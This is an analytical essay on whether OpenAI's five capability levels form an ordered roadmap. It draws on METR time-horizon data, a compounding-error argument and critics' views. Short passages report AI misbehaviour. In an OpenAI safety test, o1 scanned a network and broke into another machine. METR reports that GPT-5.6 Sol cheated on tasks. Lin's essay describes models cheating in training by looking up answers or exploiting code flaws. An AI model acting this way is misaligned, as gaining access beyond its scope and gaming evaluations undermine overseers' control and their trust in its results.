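# Do AI capability milestones form an ordered roadmap? Conversation, reasoning, agency, innovation and organisational performance

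## The five levels and what it means to call them ordered

In July 2024 OpenAI told its employees that it tracks its progress by five levels of artificial intelligence: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. The lowest level is software that can hold a conversation, and the highest is software that can do the work of an entire organisation. Numbering the levels suggests that AI will reach these abilities in that order, and perhaps that no other order is possible. People disagree about both suggestions, partly because they define "ordered" and terms such as "agent" differently.

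### What OpenAI told its staff

OpenAI presented the levels at an all-hands meeting on 9 July 2024, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward ‘human-level’ problem solving*. Executives told employees that they believed the company was at level 1 and about to reach level 2. They also demonstrated a research project built on GPT-4 that OpenAI thought showed new skills close to human reasoning. Executives and other senior leaders had drawn up the list. They regarded it as a work in progress, and the company planned to collect comments from employees, investors and its board and perhaps adjust the levels.

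Two sets of wording for the five levels reached the public, Bloomberg's own description and the definitions in an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* reprinted the document's definitions.

| Level | Name | OpenAI's document, as reprinted by Axios | Bloomberg's description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language | The kind of AI available in 2024, which converses with people |
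| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days taking actions for a user |
| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations |
| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same |

The two versions differ most at levels 3 and 4. At level 3, taking an action is a much weaker requirement than working for several days, since a program that sends one email has taken an action. At level 4, aiding in invention is much easier than inventing. Bloomberg reported no test that a system would have to pass to reach any level.

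The list also omitted artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as an autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out the omission the day after Bloomberg's story. She noted that AGI mattered to OpenAI commercially because its licence to Microsoft covered only technology that preceded AGI. She also wrote that OpenAI could just as well skip a level or two, although the tiers might seem to imply steady progress.

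### The kinds of system involved

A general-purpose language model, such as GPT-4, learns patterns from very large amounts of text and can then do many different language tasks. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length, writing out intermediate steps, before it answers. An agent with tools is a language model connected to other software, such as a web browser, a memory store or a program that runs code. It repeatedly plans, acts and takes in the result.

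These descriptions overlap, because the same model can answer questions in a chat window and operate a browser. The descriptions also concern how a system is built, whereas OpenAI's levels concern what it achieves. A reasoning model may therefore fall short of level 2, and many products sold as agents fall short of level 3 as Bloomberg describes it.

A specialist system is an AI built for one domain, such as chess. Some systems are hard to classify as either specialist or general-purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to many tasks. But those tasks are all in biology, and AlphaFold 3 cannot hold a conversation, so it counts as a specialist system for questions about the five levels. If specialist systems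 count, a system can produce something new to science without ever being able to hold a conversation.

### Five different sorts of thing

Each level is defined by a different kind of property. "Chatbot" describes a way of interacting, in which a person writes and the system replies. "Reasoner" describes a skill. "Agent" describes a way of operating, at length and without a person directing each step. "Innovator" refers to a kind of output, and "organisation" to the scale of the work.

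Google DeepMind had published a different set of levels in 2023. They run from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman", and grade a system's performance against people's. A system that performs at expert standard necessarily performs at competent standard. Reaching one of OpenAI's levels does not guarantee having reached the ones below it, because conversation, skill, independence, novelty and scale are not amounts of one quantity. They might still turn out to rise together, but showing that would take evidence from AI systems, because it does not follow from the list.

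Level 3 is the oddest entry because it depends partly on developers' choices. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that need not track capability. In its example, an agent is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and only the user's involvement varies while the model's capability stays constant. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) separates three ingredients: autonomy, which depends on how people configure the system; the actions available to it, which depend on its tools; and the complexity of the goals it can pursue by breaking them down and replanning over long periods. A company can grant the first two in an afternoon, but changing settings won't give an agent the ability to make good use of several unsupervised days.

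Axios compared OpenAI's ladder to the levels of driving automation, which carmakers use to describe how much of the driving a car does for itself. But SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that defines those levels, describes them as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are labels, not a ranking, and imply nothing about merit, sophistication or order of deployment. SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a summary of the first edition from 2014, also said that the levels "imply no particular order of market introduction".

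The standard also gives an example where the level numbers are misleading. At level 3, a human must be ready to take over; at level 4, the vehicle drives itself within set conditions and needs no human to take over. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at level 4 for decades, yet a level 3 car for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. The levels are defined by who does the driving, regardless of how difficult the surroundings are, so a high-level system for easy surroundings can come long before a lower-level system for difficult ones. OpenAI's levels also leave out the difficulty of the task.

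### Four meanings of "ordered"

Order in time is only the claim that the levels are reached one after another. Most people learn to read before they learn to drive, but someone who cannot read can still handle a car, and reading usually takes longer to learn than driving.

If each level depends on the one below it, nobody can reach the higher level without the lower one. But both can arrive at the same time, and the higher level can be the easier one to achieve. Electric light depends on a power supply, yet a tenant who moves into a new flat gets both on the same day, and screwing in a bulb is much easier than wiring the building.

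When people say the levels are ordered by difficulty, they mean that each level is harder than the one before, whether or not it depends on that one. Some newspapers print crosswords that get harder from Monday to Saturday, but a solver can do Saturday's first because it doesn't require Monday's answers.

Levels can also be ordered by definition, simply because the description of the higher level includes the lower one. A footballer must score two goals before completing a hat-trick, for example, because a hat-trick means three goals. Most of OpenAI's levels, as published, are not ordered this way. The description of innovators, "AI that can aid in invention", does not require them to act independently for days, as agents do. But it is easy to add that requirement without noticing, for example by describing an innovator as an agent that also makes discoveries. Agents must then come before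 innovators, but only because of the definition, not because of any fact about AI.

So none of the first three claims implies the others, although dependence comes close to implying the other two. If B is impossible without A, then B cannot come first, and reaching B from nothing cannot take less total effort than reaching A. But B could still follow years later or at once, and the extra step could be large or trivial. This matters for forecasting because, even if acting independently requires reasoning, any system that reasons well enough could turn out to act independently as soon as someone connects it to tools. Levels 2 and 3 would then arrive almost together, and the roadmap would have one stage fewer than it seems to.

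The reverse inference, from release order to dependence, is even weaker. If every company released chatbots before agents, customer demand or the availability of training data might explain that order just as well as dependence would.

### Where to set the bar

All of these claims need a date or a standard at which a system counts as having reached a level, and the word "agent" shows how much that standard can vary. It can cover both a program that books a restaurant table and one that does a week of unsupervised work. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition in use. A system that calls a tool, one that pursues an objective through many steps and one that adapts its behaviour over time may all be called agents. They also quote OpenAI, which stresses accomplishing tasks independently, and its competitor Anthropic, which stresses that the model directs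 its own process and use of tools. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) adopts a minimal definition on which any component that takes a prompt and returns a response is an agent, with or without tools. On that definition every chatbot is already an agent, so levels 1 and 3 are reached at the same time.

The choice of bar can even reverse the apparent order. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, lists AI agents among existing types of system and names several products. It also lists independently executing projects of several days among the things that most experts agreed AI could not do. So at the end of 2025 AI had reached level 3 on the wording of OpenAI's document and had not reached it on Bloomberg's. The same experts agreed that AI could contribute to scientific research,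 for instance through literature reviews and data analysis, which on a generous reading is aiding in invention. Put Bloomberg's wording for level 3 beside the document's wording for level 4, and AI became an innovator before it became an agent. Swap the two wordings, and the agent comes first. Nothing about the systems has changed between the two readings. (The frontier has moved since then, but the difficulty has not gone away.)

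Level 2 is similarly loosely defined. Bloomberg's description mentions both "basic" problems and a solver with a doctorate, and it is unclear which sets the standard. Axios suspected that "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to define as AGI itself.

One response is to replace the yes-or-no question with a measurement. METR, a research group, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces the estimates for software tasks from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. No point in that series marks the change from chatbot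 to agent, so the date of the change depends on where someone draws the line.

Even with a line in place, other choices remain:

- The required rate of success. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR put that model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for success half the time, and at 27 minutes for success 80% of the time. That is a tenfold difference for a single model.
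- The precision of the estimate. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If "several days" means three working days of eight hours, the model may have cleared the bar or missed it by a wide margin.
- The kind of task. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue in November 2026 that AI manages much shorter tasks in messy real settings than on benchmarks, where a computer can score the answer.
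- Whose time counts. Bloomberg's wording has the agent itself working for several days, while METR counts the hours a person would need. A fast system could finish a week of human work before lunch.

There may be no natural threshold for reaching a level. *AGI is not a milestone* argues this for AGI: a nuclear explosion leaves no doubt that its builders have succeeded, but no single threshold of AI capability has that kind of significance. If the same is true of the five levels, the order in which they are reached always depends on the thresholds chosen. The order can still be meaningful, but anyone who claims that one level came before another should set the thresholds for both before looking up the dates, and check whether the order holds when the thresholds change.

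### Four positions

People who have thought about the list fall roughly into four camps.

1. Each level makes the next possible. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has claimed this of reasoners and agents.
2. The levels are separate capabilities with no set order, so AI could reach a higher number before a lower one.
3. The levels are degrees of one ability, and a system that gains more of it gets better at conversation, reasoning, independent action and invention together.
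4. A single level hides too much, and researchers should instead measure each ability on a scale of its own.

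## The case that each level makes the next possible

Sam Altman made this claim in September 2024, a week after OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. He told an audience at a T-Mobile event that moving from level 1 to level 2 had taken a while, but that "the most exciting thing about two is that it enables level three relatively quickly", according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry*. *ChatGPT is upgrading itself*, a Tom's Guide report of the same talk, adds that agents would then lead to systems that can innovate.

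"Enables" could mean strict dependence, where nobody can build an agent without first building a reasoner, or only that a good reasoner makes agents much easier to build. Altman's remark on its own supports the weaker reading. The stronger reading requires an explanation of what agents get from reasoning and why they can't get it any other way.

### OpenAI's forecasts after 2024

Altman repeated the claim in October 2024 at DevDay, OpenAI's conference for developers. The video commentary *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'* includes a recording in which he says that OpenAI had clearly reached level 2 with o1, and that the "one next step" was to make it "very agent-like".

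A month later Altman was more tentative. In an interview for Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* (2024), he described the levels as "our best guess roughly of the order of things", which is a claim about their order in time and leaves open whether each depends on the one before. He also said he used to expect a quick move from level 2 to level 3 and a much harder one from 3 to 4, which would need new ideas, but some demonstrations had changed his mind. In one, at a hackathon, the startup Camfer used o1 to improve an airfoil repeatedly, until a shape that could not fly had competitive lift. Altman concluded that people could get a huge amount of innovation out of existing models by using them creatively.

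The airfoil example fits poorly with the claim that each level strictly depends on the one before. Altman described o1 as a level 2 system and said level 3 was still to come, so if the airfoil counts as innovation, AI reached level 4 without passing through level 3. A defender could reply that proposing a shape, testing it and trying again already makes the system a small agent, but this keeps the levels in order by loosening the definition of an agent.

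OpenAI's later forecasts dropped the level numbers but kept the sequence. In January 2025 Altman predicted that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. A year later, Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* treated that forecast as a failure. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that agents that could do real cognitive work had arrived, that systems with novel insights would probably follow in 2026, and that useful robots might come in 2027. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) forecast "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. This was too cautious, since AI had settled long-standing open problems in mathematics before the end of 2026.

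The company also set itself targets for automating its own research:

- In October 2025 Altman called it plausible that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.
- In March 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, described the planned researcher as a system of many agents, like "a whole research lab in a data center". The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports that he expected such data centres eventually to take over the work of entire corporations.
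- By June the goal had softened. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, wrote that AI systems might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028 "in tandem with our own researchers". The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* contrasted this with the earlier aim of full autonomy, and could not tell whether the reasons were technical or social.
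- In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had its intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

An intern that handles tasks of a few days sounds like level 3 as Bloomberg worded it. But over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so these agents were still some way from working for days on their own.

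### What each level could contribute to the next

The best-supported link is between pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, and reasoning. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, said in a 2025 interview with Sequoia Capital, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, that pretraining gives a model an intuitive sense of how to answer a question, and that reasoning was the "missing piece". He compared reasoning to multiplying two five-digit numbers, which most people can do only with a scratch pad. Reasoning training teaches a model to use a scratch pad of its own.

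A model can't learn to reason just by copying people, because people publish their conclusions but leave out most of their thinking. It has to find useful chains of thought by trial and error, while training reinforces the ones that work. This requires some early successes. A network with random settings would write gibberish and almost never find a right answer, whereas a pretrained model solves some problems from the start. McGrew added that a lab that changes the architecture of its models has to pretrain again and then repeat the reasoning training.

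However, pretraining is not the same as level 1, conversation. Much of what makes a pretrained model pleasant to talk to comes from a separate stage, post-training. McGrew said that post-training was about personality, while pretraining and reasoning were about intelligence. His account gives good reason to think that reasoning models need the same foundation in learned language as chatbots, but no reason to think that they need to be chatbots first.

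The argument that agency depends on reasoning is that an agent must plan, notice when something has gone wrong and find another way. o1 did this in one of OpenAI's safety tests, described by Axios. It had to exploit a vulnerability in software on a particular server. When that server turned out to be down, o1 scanned the network, gained access to another machine and got the information it needed there.

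McGrew's account also fits Altman's phrase "relatively quickly". He said the most interesting difference between o1-preview and o3 was that o3 could use tools in the middle of its chain of thought. OpenAI had wanted this ability while it was training o1, and took about six months to build and release it.

But some of McGrew's other recollections fit the weaker reading better. He says OpenAI's researchers could see in 2020 that they would eventually want a model that used a computer, but the lack of multimodality, the ability to handle images and other media as well as text, held them up for years. An agent that clicks on things has to see the screen, and vision is not on OpenAI's list.

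Language models have also made robots cheaper to train and more general. OpenAI spent years teaching a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, while companies that build on today's frontier models can take on laundry folding and many other jobs in months. But OpenAI's robot hand worked without a language model.

The argument that agency makes innovation possible rests on how much trial and error research takes. METR, the research group that measures time horizons, looked at a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed. An agent that can test ideas all night should therefore find more improvements.

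The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to attempt a contest. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. Better agents therefore produced real but small improvements. The contest's maintainer thought many of the models' ideas weren't very original, and people were still better value on larger budgets. Running more experiments evidently helps, but something else limits the quality of the ideas.

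The argument is weakest for the last step, from agents to organisations. Altman told Y Combinator that level 5 was "slightly amorphous" and meant doing what innovators do at the scale of a whole company. His interviewer, Garry Tan, suggested that several agents correcting one another already sound like a tiny organisation. Neither explained how the agents would divide the work or settle disagreements. The individual models are not ready either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

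### How errors compound

The strongest argument that agents need something like reasoning is arithmetical. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* regardless of what happened before, and one failure ruins the task. The chance of completing the task is then *p*ⁿ.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
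| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | about 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | about 6,931 steps |

The last column comes from setting *p*ⁿ equal to 0.5, which gives *n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*. When *p* is close to 1, *n* is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate tenfold makes the feasible task ten times as long.

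Someone chatting with a model would barely notice if its accuracy rose from 99% to 99.9%. But on a task that requires 100 correct steps in a row, the same improvement would take the model from usually failing to usually succeeding. Agents could therefore seem to arrive suddenly even if the underlying models improve gradually.

Reasoning matters here because a system can also recover from its mistakes. If an agent gets 1 step in 100 wrong but notices and repairs nine out of ten of these errors, only 1 step in 1,000 does lasting damage. The agent can then manage about 693 steps without being any more accurate at the first attempt. If reasoning training teaches models to check their work, it could turn a chatbot that gets lost after an hour into an agent that works all day.

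Real tasks don't fit the formula's assumptions exactly. An agent that misreads its instructions may do every later step carefully and still fail, while many small mistakes do no harm. The formula helps explain why reliability matters, but it is a poor predictor of how any particular agent will perform.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is similar to the last column of the table, but with human working time in place of steps. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. It works as follows:

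1. People with relevant expertise attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, with extra pay for speed or success. The length of each task is the geometric mean of the successful people's times, according to a blogger's review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.
2. Each AI model attempts each task about eight times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out this step and the one before it.
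4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model an even chance, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists 80% horizons too.

Kwa and colleagues estimated o3's time horizon at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. They attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. This is about what we would expect if the compounding argument is right.

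By 2026 the models were becoming too capable for METR's test to measure well. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, and Anthropic's Mythos model then reached about 16 hours, a figure Marcus discusses in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people that long or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June METR gave three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks: 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of them robust. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

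The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that METR's results might follow a simple rule, in which an AI agent runs the same risk of failing for each extra minute a task would take a person. The agent's chance of success then decays exponentially with task length, so an agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. An agent with half-life *H* completes a task of length *t* with probability 2^(−*t*/*H*), which is *p*ⁿ with minutes in place of steps. Ord explained this by proposing that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task.

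The rule implies that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its half-life, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 10 minutes. Marcus similarly objects that 50% success is a low bar and that a graph based on it doesn't measure reliability.

Later data fit the rule less well. For example, the rule predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but METR estimated 27 minutes. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* notes that the 50% and 80% horizons used to grow together but have recently diverged, possibly because noise has inflated the newest 50% estimates.

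Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found another departure from Ord's rule. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AIs. Under Ord's rule, an agent with a half-life of one hour should complete 98% of two-minute tasks but only 71% of half-hour ones. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of task length, so progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks was a much bigger achievement than progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones.

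Length is only part of what makes a task hard for AI. The constant failure rate is still a useful first approximation, and it leads people to ask about reliability, which is easy to overlook in the 50% figures.

### A sequence with a stated mechanism

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a clearer reason for the order of its roadmap. In its forecasts, AI first automates coding and then the rest of AI research, including judging which experiments are worth running. Automated coders let researchers run experiments faster, the experiments produce better training methods, and those methods lead sooner to an AI that can do the research itself. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that a METR researcher has published a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model.

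On this view, automated research would be possible without automated coding, but it would come later. Stating the mechanism makes the forecast easier to check. If companies automate their coding and their research doesn't speed up, the link is weaker than the forecasters thought.

OpenAI's figures from September 2026 offer a partial check. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents' total running time had been lower than the time people worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, described this as agents doing three days' work for every one that the researchers do, but the figure measures running time and is a poor guide to how much the agents got done. The number of experiments per researcher was also at its highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.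 But the company's computing power had grown too, and OpenAI expected research as a whole to speed up by less than these figures, because the parts hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

High-level planning still made up a tiny share of the text the agents produced. This is consistent with coding coming first and the choice of research questions later. But a good plan can be very short, so planning is probably more important than its share of the text suggests.

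In a more damaging comparison, Naam finds that the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart had implied. This is strong evidence against the forecast's dates, but weaker evidence against its order.

### Does an agent need a doctorate?

The compounding argument shows that long tasks need reliability, which is different from the doctorate-level problem-solving in Bloomberg's description of Level 2. Copying 1,000 invoices into a ledger requires no advanced reasoning, but an agent needs about a 99.93% chance of getting each one right to have an even chance of a flawless ledger. Conversely, a model might solve a very hard physics problem in one attempt and still lose track of a simple task that takes hours. Researchers have seen models make execution errors even when given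 the complete plan.

Reliability can also come from outside the model. A programming agent can run its code, read the error message and try again, and tests will catch mistakes the model would have missed. Marcus thinks much of the recent progress probably comes from tools like code interpreters and software that verifies results, and less from larger models. If he is right, good checks could make a mediocre reasoner a better agent than a brilliant one that lacks them.

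The defender's best answer is that such checks exist only where someone has built them. An agent that works for several days in a real company will meet problems that nobody foresaw or wrote a test for, so it will have to work out for itself whether things are going well. That seems right, and it means that level 3, as Bloomberg describes it, requires some reasoning. But it requires less than doctorate-level reasoning, and how much less probably varies with the job.

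A simpler problem with the step from level 1 to level 2 is that computers reasoned long before they could hold a conversation. The Logic Theorist, a program from 1956, proved dozens of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a foundational work of logic. In 1996 a theorem prover called EQP settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. A year later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by searching through enormous numbers of possible move sequences. Agents have a similar history. Altman told Y Combinator that OpenAI worked on robots and on agents that played video games before it turned to large language models.

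All of these were specialist systems, and the claim is much more plausible if it is restricted to general-purpose ones. For AI built on language models, pretraining makes reasoning training possible, and reasoning makes capable agents easier to build. But the restricted claim describes only one way of building AI, the one OpenAI chose.

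## The case that the levels are separate capabilities with no set order

David Manheim, who researches risks from AI, objected to OpenAI's list in July 2024, the month Bloomberg reported it. He thought the five items were different things that AI might do, and he saw no reason to expect them in that order.

### Manheim's argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Calling the items levels, and using them to track progress, implies that OpenAI knows what each one would require. It also implies that the items will come in the listed sequence.
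2. Among people, these abilities come apart. Many people act independently but couldn't do what a person with a doctorate can do unaided. Many grocery stores, taxi companies and factories run well without employing anyone with a doctorate.
3. In mid-2024 developers were already working on agents meant to do several days of human work without supervision. Manheim thought these failed partly because the underlying models were weak and partly because the agents needed better structures around them. Developers could improve those structures without first building a level 2 reasoner.
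4. So a future system could be an agent without being a reasoner, an innovator that can't work alone for days, or an organisation that can't innovate.

Manheim didn't predict any of these. He said it was unclear whether effective innovators would come before or after systems that work independently, and that nobody knew which combination GPT-5 would be. GPT-5, released in 2025, was a strong reasoner that could handle software tasks of about three hours, so it wasn't an agent without reasoning. Whether it was an innovator that couldn't work alone depends on how much invention level 4 requires.

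Manheim also argued that OpenAI's upper levels describe superintelligence, although Bloomberg had reported them as steps towards "human-level" AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence: a mind like a person's but much faster, a mind of much higher quality, and a large group of lesser minds that together outperform any existing one. Manheim matched level 2 to the first form, since language models already answer faster than people and recall more, level 4 to the second, and level 5 to the third. If he is right, the levels mix three different ways of surpassing people, and it's hard to see why they should come in that order.

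This criticism depends on a demanding reading of the levels. AI that aids in invention might be no better than a good laboratory assistant. Bostrom's third form requires a system that far outperforms anything that exists now across many fields, and an AI that ran one ordinary company would fall well short of that. Manheim himself acknowledged that OpenAI might mean systems only as capable as people and their organisations.

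Finally, he said the scheme looked more like marketing, designed to persuade people that OpenAI's systems would develop predictably. OpenAI did plan to show the levels to investors, which gives his suspicion some support. But a company can advertise a forecast that is also correct, so his suspicion is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't suggest that the order is wrong.

### What a counterexample would prove

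Strict dependence is a claim about every possible system, so a single real agent that isn't a reasoner would refute it for levels 2 and 3. Manheim's out-of-order systems were hypothetical, so they can't refute it. They do show that the published descriptions allow such systems, and that anyone who thinks them impossible needs to explain why.

Even a real counterexample to strict dependence would not disprove the order in time. If the first reasoner appeared in 2024, the first agent in 2026, and an agent that could barely reason in 2027, then agency would not strictly depend on reasoning, but reasoners would still have come first. The order in time would be wrong only if an agent appeared before any reasoner existed.

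The order of difficulty would survive as well, since a harder task need not depend on an easier one.

The cheap agent also shows that "dependence" can mean two things. Its developers may have trained it on examples written by a strong reasoner. If so, the agent works without doctorate-level reasoning, but nobody could have built it until someone had built a reasoner. A defender of Sam Altman's claim could therefore concede that agents needn't be reasoners themselves and still insist that developers need reasoners before they can make agents. To refute this version, a critic has to examine how an agent was made as well as what it can do.

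### Whether the human examples carry over

Shopkeepers like Manheim's do act independently for years without doctorates, but they are poor evidence about what a machine could do without reasoning, because their work requires it. When a freezer breaks down on a Saturday, a shopkeeper has to work out which food to save, whom to ring and what to tell customers. An AI that reasoned about such unfamiliar problems as dependably as an ordinary shopkeeper would have been a remarkable reasoner in 2024.

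The vague wording of level 2 makes the example harder to use. If the standard is "basic problem-solving", most shopkeepers meet it and so aren't a counterexample. If the standard is doctorate-level reasoning, the example works, but it refutes only the claim that agents need reasoning at that level.

People also have other abilities that affect how much reasoning a job takes. A shopkeeper remembers last week's delivery, sees that the milk has gone off and learns from mistakes at work. A language model with a worse memory might have to reason better than the shopkeeper to run the same shop. But it also has far more factual knowledge, so it might need to work out less.

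The example of organisations applies better to AI because it depends on the work, not on who does it. Driving passengers around a town requires no inventions, so an AI that ran a taxi company could do the work of an organisation without being an innovator. OpenAI could rule this out by requiring level 5 systems to do the work of any organisation, including a drug company, but the published description mentions only "an organization".

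### Yang Zhilin's two routes

Yang Zhilin, the founder of the Chinese AI company Moonshot, came to a similar view. The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook*, a newsletter's summary of a long interview he gave in 2025, describes reasoning and agency as two separate technical paths. The first trains a model to think for longer, and the second trains it to act and respond to the results. Yang compared a pure reasoning model to a brain in a fish tank. Both paths let a model produce more text before it gives its final answer, but only agency brings in new information from outside.

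Yang's example was Anthropic's Claude. In the newsletter's rough translation, he said that its reasoning performance was "not very high" but its performance as an agent was "very high". This is better evidence than the shopkeepers because Claude is a machine, but it only compares Claude with its rivals. Claude in 2025 still reasoned much better than the chatbots of 2023. The example shows that the best agent needn't be the best reasoner, but it doesn't show how well an agent could do with hardly any reasoning.

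Moonshot's own work gives some support to the idea of two routes. According to *Kimi K2*, the technical report on a model the company released in 2025, agentic abilities are rare in the text that models normally learn from. People seldom write down every action they take and what happened next. Moonshot therefore generated artificial records of agents at work and added reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever succeeds. But the report counts multi-step reasoning among the agentic abilities, so Moonshot's engineers didn't treat reasoning and agency as fully separate.

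The company later released a reasoning version, K2 Thinking, whose results also show a partial separation. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* gives its scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of graduate-level questions in many subjects:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 22.3% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5, set to high reasoning | 26.5% | 41.7% |

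GPT-5 beat K2 Thinking by 4.2 points on the exam without tools, but K2 Thinking won by 3.2 points when both could use them. If tool use simply followed from reasoning, we would expect the same model to win both times. But the gaps are small, and the scores came from different testers. The firm Artificial Analysis ran the exam without tools, while Moonshot reported the results with them. Answering exam questions with a search engine is also very different from working alone for days.

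Moonshot was working on reasoning well before K2, so its history doesn't show agents coming first, either. KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid but priorities are shifting says Moonshot AI founder* describes the launch of K0-math, a Moonshot model for mathematical reasoning, when GPT-5 was still unreleased.

Lin Junyang, the former technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, explained in a March 2026 essay why agents need training of their own. In the summary by 蔡 (2026), in *阿里千問前負責人：從訓練模型轉向訓練「智能體」*, he lists problems that a pure reasoning model never faces:

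- when to stop thinking and start acting
- which tools to use, and in what order
- what to make of incomplete or noisy feedback
- how to change the plan when an action fails
- how to keep a line of thought going through a long interaction

Tools also make it much easier for a model to cheat in training, which Lin considered the hardest problem. A model that can search may look up the answer to a problem it should be solving, and a programming agent may exploit a flaw in the code repository. The model's scores then rise without a matching gain in skill.

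But Lin still places reasoning before agentic thinking. In the text of his essay that the Chinese portal 网易 published, he describes a reasoning phase that lasted through the first half of 2025 and says agentic thinking comes next. Two abilities can need different training and still arrive one after the other. Lin also describes agentic thinking as reasoning through action, so a developer who has solved the problem of reasoning may have a head start on agentic thinking.

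### Level 4 before level 3

Yang also suggested that AI may need to reach part of level 4 before it can complete level 3. He counted AI that helps to train other AI as innovation, and thought agents might need such help before they could generalise to kinds of work that their training didn't cover.

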